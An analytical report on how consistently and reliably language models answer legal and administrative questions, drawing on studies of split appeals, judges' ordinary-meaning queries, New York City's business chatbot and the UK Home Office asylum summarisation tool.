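A system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without one. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it would first need to run for a billion hours without failing. By the same formula, a tool that has passed 3,000 runs in a row has about a 3% chance of passing the next 100,000 without a failure. Greater confidence requires good evidence from outside the test.

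Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because common faults show up early and rare ones remain. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so an agency that rewrites a model's instructions after a failure can't simply count earlier clean runs as evidence that the new version is reliable.

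Combining several systems helps less when they tend to fail on the same inputs. If three models each gave the wrong answer on 1% of files, independently, a majority vote would be wrong on only about 0.03%. If they all failed on the same files, the vote would still be wrong on 1%. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict, since some inputs are hard for everyone. Proving that shared failures are rare enough would take as much testing as proving the combined system reliable.

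Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. Many language model tools fit this description, since an office may send a tool a few hundred files a week and a tester can run thousands overnight. But someone has to check the answers, and at ten minutes per summary, 3,000 summaries take 500 hours and 30,000 take 5,000 hours. Software can mark yes-or-no answers much faster if the correct answers are known.

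Safety engineers therefore rely on more than testing. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from explicit claims about what a system will do and under which conditions, because no system is dependable in every respect. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs, small changes to designs with a long record, and mathematical proofs of particular properties. They also suggest putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems and keeping monitors as independent of the main system as possible. Each of these measures gives some reason for confidence before testing begins, but Littlewood and Strigini thought that all of them together would still fall well short of the aviation target.

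Some industries have instead limited what they claim for software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower risk also needed other protection. Supporting a claim at that limit would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. The aviation software standard set no numerical target and gave guidance on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini considered this insufficient. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but notes that extremely low failure rates are hard to demonstrate.

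The acceptable failure rate depends on the use. Most legal and administrative uses don't need a rate as low as one in a billion, and a moderately reliable tool may improve on people who make frequent mistakes. Where the acceptable rate is too low to test, the agency can add a separate check, as a nuclear plant does. Suppose a model leaves an arrest out of one summary in 1,000. A simple program could search each transcript for words such as "arrested" and "detained" and, if it finds one, flag the summary if it doesn't mention an arrest or detention. If the program catches nine out of ten of the model's omissions, the combined failure rate falls to 1 in 10,000. Testers would have to measure the program's catch rate on transcripts where the model had failed, because an interpreter's unusual phrase for an arrest could cause both the model and the program to miss it.

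## Evidence from law

A language model given the same hard appeal twice may find for a different side each time. To see how often this happens, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 two-to-one decisions by three-judge panels of the US federal Courts of Appeals, one level below the Supreme Court. Each case was hard enough that experienced judges disagreed.

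OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into about 665 words, with three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each party. It changed the names because the original decisions were almost certainly in the tested models' training data. It was instructed to make the two arguments equally strong and not to hint at who had won.

The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 20 times, in identical words and at a temperature of 0. Each model reasoned step by step and then, in reply to a second request, named the party that should win. They counted a model as unstable on a question if it did not name the same party all 20 times.

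| Model | Questions with both outcomes | Share of the 500 | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These shares are higher than the chance that two lawyers who each ask once will get opposite answers. A question counts the same whether the model answered it 19 to 1 or 10 to 10, although only 10% of pairs of runs disagree in the first case and 53% in the second. For GPT-4o, the chance that two runs disagree on a randomly chosen question must be between about 4% and 23%. It is more likely to be in the lower part of that range, because on many of the unstable questions only one or two answers differed from the rest. For Claude 3.5, the range is about 1% to 6%.

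The researchers also gave 50 of the questions to o1, which runs at a fixed temperature of 1. It returned both outcomes on 14 of them (28%, ±12 percentage points). Longer reasoning may therefore make a model more consistent, but the sample is small.

Agreement with the courts near 50% is very weak evidence that the models are incompetent. The dissenting judges disagreed with the court in all 500 cases, and that doesn't show that they were incompetent. The summaries also left out much of what might have decided a case, because o1 had balanced the arguments, while the judges had the full briefs and record. The models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of decisions, far more often than they agreed with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that this may be because the summaries favoured one side or because similar training produces similar answers.

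The paper also reports that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini slightly worse, with margins of error of about one percentage point. Those margins were calculated as if the 10,000 calls to each model were independent, but the calls were 20 repeats of 500 questions. After a correction for repeated prompts, Claude's margin of error is more than four points, so its score of 52.9% can't be distinguished from the 50% expected by chance.

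A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had found for different sides. The expert found none of the analysis unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently in each run. One case concerned a restriction on commercial speech, which is lawful only if it is no more extensive than necessary. The models upheld the restriction or struck it down depending on whether they found that it met this standard. The paper doesn't report how many pairs the expert read, so this result doesn't show that unsound reasoning is rare. But it suggests that a lawyer could read one of these answers carefully and find no sign that the next run would go the other way.

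### Newer models

Developers have replaced all four models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models, although the questions and code are public. The closest recent evidence comes from easier legal tasks.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade a set of 15 Thai bar-exam essay answers three times each, at a temperature of 0. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Claude's marks hardly changed between runs, while the other two models' marks usually changed a little, and GPT-5.4 Pro's changed considerably on one answer. In the contract test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 answered identical requests with almost perfect consistency. These results are much more consistent than those of 2025, but marking an essay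 and finding a clause are different tasks from choosing a winner in a case that divides judges.

Real disputes also vary in ways that tests with identical prompts miss. People who need legal help rarely write like lawyers, so *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote questions from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, in the style of a calm layperson and then a distressed one. The rewording affected three frontier models differently, and at least one was almost unaffected. An agency would therefore have to test the specific model it plans to buy.

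Advocates also vary in quality. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro decide cases after reading arguments that other models wrote for each side, presented in random order. A model could decide a case the same way every time it reads a fixed summary, yet change its decision when one side has a better advocate. Human judges presumably do this as well, since clients pay for good advocates.

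### Asking a model what a word means

Many US cases depend on how ordinary speakers would understand a word in a contract or statute. In the Eleventh Circuit case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom proposed that courts consider asking language models. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, and the parties disagreed about whether this was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Newsom read the dictionaries and looked at photographs of the work but still couldn't decide. A clerk then asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means, and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts. ChatGPT answered that it could. The answer didn't affect the result, because the court decided against Snell on the ground that he had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment.

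Newsom mainly argues that models learn from an enormous range of everyday writing, so they should be good at predicting how people use words. He adds that they take account of context and cost little. A judge can also publish every question and answer, whereas judges seldom explain why they preferred one dictionary to another. Surveys would measure usage more directly, but courts have no time to poll the public about each disputed word.

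He took seriously the objections that models make things up, that they learn little from people who write little online, and that lawyers might rephrase a question until they get the answer they want. He replied to the last objection that lawyers can also pick the dictionary that suits them, and that asking several models and disclosing the research would limit the problem. He wanted model answers to count as one source among several, and not to settle a case mechanically.

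Newsom encountered run-to-run variation himself a few months later, in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). A robber had received a longer sentence because he had "physically restrained" a victim, and the question was whether threatening someone with a gun counts. Newsom asked Claude for the phrase's ordinary meaning, then repeated the question word for word and got a shorter answer with fewer examples. This unsettled him because a printed dictionary doesn't change within seconds. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, in a new chat every time. The length and examples varied, but in his reading all 30 answers described restraint by bodily contact or a physical object. He took this agreement as grounds for confidence. According to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, he likened the small differences to the variation in answers from a survey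 of millions of Americans.

Thirty runs are a sensible check, but Newsom asked only for a definition, and a consistent definition can still leave open how it applies to a case. ChatGPT's first answer mentioned "physical force or some kind of device", and a prosecutor could argue that a gun is a device. Two of the models he used, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, where they sometimes changed their answer about which side should win. Newsom knew he was asking the more general question and defended doing so, arguing that judges use dictionaries for the same purpose.

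His 30 runs also used a single wording. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing the wording, using 138 short insurance disputes based on real policies. More than 1,300 native English speakers in the US had already judged the disputes, with about 30 people judging each one. The researchers asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered, wording the question in nine ways. One version was a plain question, and another reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes". In others, the researchers asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered or whether the model disagreed with a statement. Two versions offered the answers as options A and B.

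Most of the models were small or medium-sized and had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument relies on the amount of text that models learn from. The score was the probability of the answer's first token, so the models could not reason before answering.

When the question was plain, three models each gave a single answer to all 138 disputes, and three more each gave a single answer to at least 127. Most people thought the policyholder was covered in 84 of the disputes and not covered in the other 54. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks. A court that tested one by repeating the plain question would find it consistent, even though its answer rarely or never changed from one dispute to another.

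The models were rarely consistent across the nine forms, which all led to the same result in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Part of the explanation is a bias toward particular answers. A model that always answered "yes" or "A" would find for the policyholder under five forms and against under four, whatever the facts, and one small Llama model split exactly five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes. Some of the forms were also hard for anyone, such as the one that asked whether the reader disagreed that the policyholder was not covered. But even with the four most troublesome forms removed, the other five agreed on only 33% of disputes.

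GPT-4, the only commercial model in the study, was much more consistent than the others. In 125 of the 138 disputes, at least seven of its nine answers agreed. All nine agreed in only five disputes, so a lawyer could have got either result in the other 133 by choosing the form of the question.

The models' agreement with people was moderate at best. GPT-4's probabilities on the plain question explained about 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought the policyholder was covered, and the best open model's explained 52%. With a cut-off fitted to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority view on 83% of disputes, while always answering "covered" would have matched it on 61%. In one dispute, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, and the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 gave a high probability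 that she was covered, but only 17% of people thought she was.

Scholars read such figures in opposite ways. Purushothama and colleagues describe work by Martínez, who found that GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions from real US cases and concluded that it tracked public understanding at least as well as the courts did. Purushothama's team replies that a judge should hesitate to use a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning of its errors. Both can be right, because Martínez compares the model with a court, while Purushothama's team compares it with what a court would need from a tool.

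Newer models are less sensitive to wording. Purushothama and colleagues report that Petersen and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2026 and found it fairly robust when it reasoned before answering, though it still diverged from human judgments. *Speaking of Language* (2026) similarly describes the best commercial models as less sensitive than smaller ones but still capable of giving an implausible yes-or-no answer. For courts, rewording seems to be becoming a smaller problem than consistent answers that ordinary speakers would reject.

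By contrast, Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the meaning of "vehicle" and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real answers. That is weaker than showing that the two match, and the survey was public before GPT-4o existed, so it may have been in the training data. Kruse proposes a tool with a locked prompt, which would stop lawyers from trying wordings until they get the answer they want, but somebody would still have to choose the prompt. When McAdams and Engel compared GPT's answers with survey responses, some prompts failed and one worked best. A court would therefore need human answers, at least for some words, to know which prompt to trust, even though the model was meant to replace the survey.

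*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) created questions with a known answer by removing a term from real signed contracts and asking people and language models to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. Different models consistently gave the same answer under various prompts. Where the parties had agreed to something unusual, the models were right only about 60% of the time, but still did better than any human group. So models can reliably find an answer when the rest of the document points to it. The split appeals, by contrast, are a selection of cases in which the materials supported both sides.

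### Invented citations

Lawyers are more likely to have heard of models inventing cases, which lawyers then cite in court, than of models giving inconsistent answers. An invented case is wrong even if the model repeats it on every run, whereas opposite answers to an appeal that divided the judges may both be defensible. Invented cases are also easier to catch, because anyone can look up a citation in a legal database. That check can't reveal that a model would have decided for the other party on its next run.

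Researchers usually count fabrications and other false statements together as hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search real documents before they answer, and found hallucinations in between 17% and 33% of responses. The definition included errors of law and real sources that did not support the claim, so wholly invented cases made up a smaller share. The tests date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

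The two failures interact. *Place Matters* (2025) studied hallucinations in answers about the law of different places, using the same versions of the three models as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme. In early tests, the models often varied their answers to identical questions, even at a temperature of 0, so the researchers asked each question ten times and scored only the most frequent answer. This makes the measured hallucination rate less dependent on chance, but a tenant who asks once may get one of the rarer answers, which the study did not score. The paper also cites earlier findings that answers which recur across runs are less likely to be hallucinations, so repeating a question can help expose an invented case.

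Newsom expected hallucinations to become rarer, and thought them less worrying for general questions about meaning than for specific questions with specific answers. He also said that human lawyers misstate the law, sometimes on purpose. That is a fair point about honesty, but it doesn't address a model that switches which side it favors without misstating anything.

### Judges disagree too

Judges, like models, can reach different decisions on the same case. In all 500 cases that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, the three-judge panel split two to one over who should win. Only one of the three pairs of judges on each panel therefore agreed, while any two of the models agreed on at least 70% of decisions. The comparison is unfair to the judges, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases on which the judges had split, but it does show that it is hard to answer such questions consistently.

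Better evidence comes from giving many judges the same file. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Partridge and Eldridge asked 50 federal judges to propose sentences based on the files of 20 real cases. For one man convicted of extortion, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a large fine. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared judges' records in asylum cases. Colombian applicants at the Miami immigration court had an 88% chance of success before one judge and a 5% chance before another. The judges heard different applicants, but differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

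Whole courts also disagree. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, who also wrote separately in *Deleon*, counted five federal appeals courts, including her own, that treated a robber as having physically restrained people if he controlled their movements with a gun. Others, such as the Seventh and Ninth Circuits, required more. At the time, the same robbery could therefore carry different recommended sentences in Florida and California.

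These studies compare different judges, so they are comparable to testing different models, not to repeating a prompt on one model. The equivalent of 20 identical runs would be one judge deciding the same case 20 times with no memory of the earlier decisions, which nobody can arrange. A single judge may or may not be much more consistent than a group of judges. Anyone comparing judges with a model needs to specify which kind of variation the tool would replace. If every judge in Miami used the same model, applicants might face less variation between courtrooms, even if the model's answers varied on some files, but they would also all face the same errors.

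Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert review found that the models gave sound reasons for both sides, which weakens the defense of human judging on the grounds that judges give reasons. But a judge's reasons also commit her in later cases. A judge who finds one restriction on advertising too broad will have to explain herself if she upholds a similar one next month, and lawyers will quote her first opinion to her. A model has no record of its earlier runs unless somebody supplies it.

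The Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, who had settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare language models to him. The comparison is a little unfair because a model's answer, unlike a coin toss, depends heavily on the case. But if 19 of 20 runs on the same case favour the employer and one favours the employee, nothing in the case explains the difference.

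Human decisions are also signed and open to appeal, which helped resolve the dispute over "physically restrained". Rosenbaum listed the conflicting decisions and argued that her own court had misread the phrase. Newsom agreed, and both asked the full court to reconsider. The published decisions made the conflict visible, and the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, later settled it by amending the rule. Since November 2025, the longer sentence has required restraint by physical contact or confinement. A model's unpublished summary or recommendation can't be challenged in the same way unless the judge discloses it, as Newsom did. Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat model predictions as contestable evidence, which would make them subject to the rules of evidence.

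Appeals work less well when the disagreement is about facts or discretion. Appeal courts usually defer to the first judge on whether a witness was truthful, and they correct mistakes more readily than reasonable choices they would not have made. An asylum seeker who is assigned a strict judge may therefore have no error to appeal. Signed reasons and a right of appeal help resolve conflicts over what a phrase means, but they do little about the gap between judges in Miami.

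A lawyer can run a model repeatedly and file only a favourable answer. A litigant can't rerun a judge, and this is sometimes seen as an advantage because it makes the decision final and prevents shopping for a result. If a model favours the claimant in 30% of runs, a claimant's lawyer who runs the question five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one favourable analysis. Rewording the question may produce one faster. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) showed how easily small edits to Newsom's own questions could change a model's judgment. Disclosing the final prompt and answer would not reveal the earlier attempts, so a lawyer would have to disclose every run. But a court can also run the model a few more times to check whether its answer is steady, which it can't do with a judge.

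### Whether instability is a useful sign of doubt

An adviser who says a split appeal "could go either way" is giving good advice. If a model's answers vary most on the closest cases, the variation similarly indicates which cases are close, and users would lose that information if the tool always gave the same confident answer.

In some systems, a verdict that changes between repeated runs marks a near-tie. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev, a system that picks from fixed answers, five times over a set of marking decisions on chemistry answers. With two of its question formats, Jev changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of the decisions. Every decision that changed had an average probability within 0.1 of an even split.

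Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results suggest that the cases that are near-ties for a model don't closely match the ones lawyers find hard. If instability tracked the difficulty of a case, the three models should mostly have been unstable on the same questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected if their instability were unrelated, and the correlations between pairs of models were only 0.12 to 0.18. Some of the instability is probably shared, but most of it was specific to one model.

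A steady answer is even less informative about how hard a case is. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions, but at least one federal judge had disagreed with the court's result in every one of those cases. A lawyer who took 20 matching answers as proof of an easy case would have been wrong each time. Because the set contains only split decisions, it can't show whether models' answers vary more on hard cases than on easy ones. Adding a few hundred unanimous decisions would answer that and be more useful than repeating the experiment on newer models.

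Whether instability helps or harms also depends on whether the judge sees it. A judge who runs a prompt once gets a well-argued answer for one side and no sign that another run could favor the other. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) recommends generating many answers to a question of meaning and grouping them to reveal considerations the judge may have missed. In the commercial speech case, this would have shown that the result depended on how strictly the court reads "necessary".

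A tool could also decline to choose when its answers conflict, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) proposes, but it may have to decline often. The small models in that study answered only about 50% to 80% of multiple-choice questions consistently, and GPT-4o, run 20 times on each of the split appeals, would have had to decline 43% of them. For those appeals, it could instead show the judge how many runs favored each side and the best analysis for each. The judge would still have to choose between two sound arguments, roughly as she did after hearing from the parties' lawyers.

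## Evidence from government administration

Most dealings with a government agency have no opposing party who could object to a bad summary, as each side can in court. When a shop owner reads an answer on a city website, or an official reads a summary of an interview, nobody is there to point out that the model might have written something different a minute later. Agencies have published very little about how often models' outputs change like this.

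### Answering the public

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to tell business owners about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city said it would offer trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. Reporters tested it the following spring. The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) describes answers stating that employers could take workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The law forbids both, though the voucher rule has rare exceptions.

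The chatbot didn't make the voucher mistake every time. It correctly told one reporter that landlords must accept vouchers, but told ten members of staff that landlords could refuse them. Eleven answers are too few to estimate an error rate, but if they were typical, taking the majority answer from five runs would have reduced the share of correct answers from one in 11 to fewer than one in 100.

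A few days later, a tenant lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot answered with a firm no. Reporters then asked the same question twice in exactly the same words. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), both answers were drastically different from the one the lawyer received. One said that the chatbot was not a lawyer, a disclaimer the reporters had never seen before, so they suspected that the city was changing the system. Three answers are too few to tell whether the differences came from chance or from an update, but in either case two tenants who asked a few days apart could have received different answers.

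A wrong answer often harms someone other than the person who reads it. If a city's chatbot wrongly tells a restaurant owner that it is legal to keep some of the waiters' tips, and the owner does so, the waiters lose money because of a conversation they never saw. They have no decision letter to appeal, and the city can't easily find them because it doesn't know which users acted on the advice.

Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business services, had mentioned Air Canada's chatbot at a panel that March and said, "That can't happen to government." The city nevertheless kept its own chatbot online, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses*. The city added a warning not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice, but when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered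 yes.

The city later improved some answers and apparently limited which questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Nobody seems to have published repeated tests of the later version. The case is good evidence that an official chatbot gave illegal advice, but the evidence about its consistency is only anecdotal, and the system dates from 2023.

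### Summarising files for officials

The UK Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool probably has the fullest public record of any summarising tool. It gives caseworkers short summaries of asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024, in two offices that the department chose because they were available. In the first pilot, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both pilots, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

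Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and withdrew 9% because they were inaccurate or missing information. Caseworkers who had the tool spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts, a 32% reduction. Only 26 users answered a survey, and about six of them (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries.

The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions from both groups and found their quality similar. This is weak evidence about the effect of bad summaries, because the specialists had already removed the ones they found. At most, it shows that the tool does not make decisions worse when an expert checks each summary first, which does not happen in ordinary use.

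The evaluation reports no repeated runs on the same transcript, so it can't show whether the tool always fails on the same cases, like system A in the earlier example, or can fail on any of them, like system B. If the errors are random, a caseworker who generated a second summary would usually get a good one, but would have no reason to try without already knowing that the first was bad.

Asked in Parliament about error rates in April 2026, the minister Alex Norris gave the figures from the 2024 pilots (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). The tool went into operation a week later, on 27 April, according to another of his answers on Parallel Parliament.

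Later figures come mostly from the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The group campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, but it took its figures from ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* summarises the figures. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed a first review. 30 of the 56 that went to a second review failed.

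These rates are hard to compare with the pilot's 9% because the Home Office seems to have changed what counts as a failure. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's description of its marking form. A summary fails if specialists judge it useless for getting an overview of the case, or if it scores 2 or below for "consistency", which here means agreement with the facts in the transcript, not across repeated runs. The form also has a score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail, whereas in the pilot missing information was a reason to withdraw one.

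The Open Rights Group emphasises that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. The 70,000 figure is rough, since it comes from the department's monthly caseload and the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The precision of the estimated failure rate depends mainly on how many summaries the specialists checked, not on what percentage they checked. If they chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate was probably between 17% and 28%. The sample is too small to show whether the tool does worse on some kinds of interview than on others.

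Outsiders can't test the tool because the Home Office has not published the prompt and describes the model only as a large language model. The Open Rights Group identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Illingworth rebuilt the prompt as best he could and set out to run it a hundred times. A rebuilt prompt may show how much summaries of this kind can vary, but it can't show how often summaries from the department's own tool vary.

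Two summaries could differ by a single word. An essay published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation describes a woman who "fled" in one version and "left" in another, where the second word makes her escape sound less urgent. If the caseworker then doubts that she was in danger, that doubt may appear in a refusal letter. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth reports that they can't see the summary. In the pilot, the summaries gave no references to the transcript, which made it harder for caseworkers to check a doubtful sentence.

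The Home Office's main safeguard is that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. A spokesperson said that the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and that the department would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces that reading. This slightly overstates the problem, because some caseworkers in the pilot used the summary to refresh their memory, and people can read a long document faster when they know what is in it. But they may also read it less carefully. The pilot relied on interviews with users to find out whether the summary had influenced them, and few people would notice or admit such influence.

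The department's second tool, Asylum Policy Search, depends more directly on wording because caseworkers type questions into it. Two officials with similar cases could phrase a question about the same country differently and get different extracts from the guidance. In the pilot, users said 82% of their queries produced enough information and references. They judged each answer on its own, so the figure doesn't show whether a colleague's wording would have produced the same answer. The Home Office has since stopped testing this tool, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

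### Recommending decisions on benefits and tax

When a model recommends whether to grant a benefit, a change in its answer can change the decision the applicant receives. California counties must send everyone who applies for food benefits a notice with the legal basis for the decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that this notice is often the only visible justification, because the process behind it may be automated or otherwise opaque. If a model would find a student eligible in four runs out of five, but the county happens to get the fifth result, the student sees only a refusal with a plausible reason.

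The best test of this risk would be to give real applications to a current model many times, in several wordings, and count how often its recommendation for each one changed. No such study of benefit, permit or tax claims seems to have been published, and this is the largest gap in the evidence on government use. In *The Lawyer That Never Thinks*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) argue that inconsistent answers lead to unequal treatment. They repeated their prompts 12 times over 30 days, but they used bar exam questions and reasoning puzzles, and developers have since replaced the models they tested. Their results therefore don't measure how often current models change their recommendations on real applications.

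*TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested whether models apply tax rules correctly. The company Column Tax gave models all the information needed to complete US personal income tax returns and compared the results with those of conventional tax software. The models consistently used the wrong tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged who was eligible. These were the leading models of mid-2025, and newer ones may do much better. The facts in a tax return are also unusually well organized, because somebody has already put them into the right boxes, whereas a benefits office often has to work them out from a letter.

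An agency can avoid run-to-run variation in the calculation itself by using a model once to help write a program, then using that program for every calculation. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) applied this approach to the US rule that lets home sellers exclude part of their profit from taxable income. Repeated runs of the program gave identical results.

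The program also exposed an ambiguity in the law. If both spouses had owned and used the home for at least two years, two readings of the statute led to the same exclusion of $500,000. In another case, one reading gave $489,583 and the other $479,167, because the phrase "whichever is applicable" does not make clear which limit applies. A language model asked about the second case might follow different readings on different runs, while a program would follow the same one every time. An official or a court would still have to decide which reading is right. If a model fills in the program's facts from the application, the result can still vary with how the model reads it.

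### Why wording is a question of equal treatment

Random variation between runs is unfair to whoever gets the bad run, but it doesn't single anyone out in advance if everyone faces the same odds. Variation caused by wording can single people out, because their wording depends on their first language, their schooling and whether they had help. An applicant with an adviser may describe her situation in the agency's own terms, while another with the same income and number of children writes a few lines on a phone. If the wording changes the tool's result, the two families are treated differently for a reason unrelated to the rules.

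A high average can hide this. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants have help and the tool is right about 97% of them, while it is right about 80% of the 100 who write unaided. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 80% = 95.3%

which looks good. Yet the unaided applicants are a tenth of the total and suffer 20 of the 47 errors.

Searches for benefits information can succeed or fail depending on how the query is worded. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) tested lexical search tools, which find documents by matching words. The tools looked reliable when queries used agency language but failed on many of the plain-language queries that people type. The agency-style queries shared 5.9 times as much vocabulary with the official texts as the plain-language ones did. For instance, "can't pay to heat my house" may share hardly any words with a page about energy assistance. Automatically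 adding related terms to the query closed part of the gap. The study measured search, not decisions, but a chatbot that answers from official pages can't use a page that its search misses. Tools that search by meaning may do better.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) comes closer to testing decisions. The researchers asked models 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits and measured whether the models were more likely to say that members of one social group qualified than members of a reference group, with groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity. The paper's general conclusion is that the way a user writes can change the answer, but 100 benefits questions can give only a rough idea of the size of any gap between groups. Like the robustness scores described earlier, an average difference between groups can also miss changes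 that cancel out.

The Home Office pilot was too small to rule out unequal outcomes. For the most common nationality, it found no significant difference between cases with and without the tool, but the evaluation acknowledges it had too few cases to test every characteristic. A study needs about 385 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the grant rate from 60% to 50%. The pilot's two groups had 334 and 95 cases across all nationalities.

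Human officials respond to style too, so a well-presented application probably helps with them. A model might even reduce that advantage if applicants used it to describe their circumstances in the agency's terms. A test that keeps the facts the same and changes only the writing could show whether it does so in practice.

### When one system makes the same mistake in every case

People who apply for benefits already experience inconsistency. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), participants in a study of US food benefits said that caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently, which made decisions hard to predict. They hoped language models would standardise those interpretations. That hope is reasonable, given how much human adjudicators disagree, but a standard interpretation can be wrong.

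Suppose 10,000 students apply for food benefits in a year, and the caseworkers who handle 4% of the applications misread the rule on student income. About 400 students get a wrong decision. If a single consistent system handles every application instead and has a 4% chance of misreading the rule, the expected number of wrong decisions is still 400, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

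A mistake on that scale is in some ways easier to find and correct. If 1% of the students appeal, the caseworkers' errors produce four appeals and the system's produce 100, all about the same rule. California publishes its appeal decisions in a public database, where somebody could spot the pattern. The agency can then correct the rule once, instead of retraining staff one at a time. But students appeal only if they suspect a mistake, which is less likely when everybody they know received the same answer. The agency must also be able to find and reopen all the earlier cases.

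Running a system again won't reveal an error that it makes every time. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax program that passed its test despite such an error. The program was part of the reference material for DeonticBench, a benchmark on applying rules. For a joint return with a taxable income of $42,876, it produced three amounts, $7,208, $5,820 and $964, of which only the first was correct. The program omitted the lower limits of the higher tax brackets, so it applied their formulas to people who earned too little to be in them. It passed because the test checked only whether it could produce $7,208. An office that used the $964 figure would have undercharged the couple by more than $6,000.

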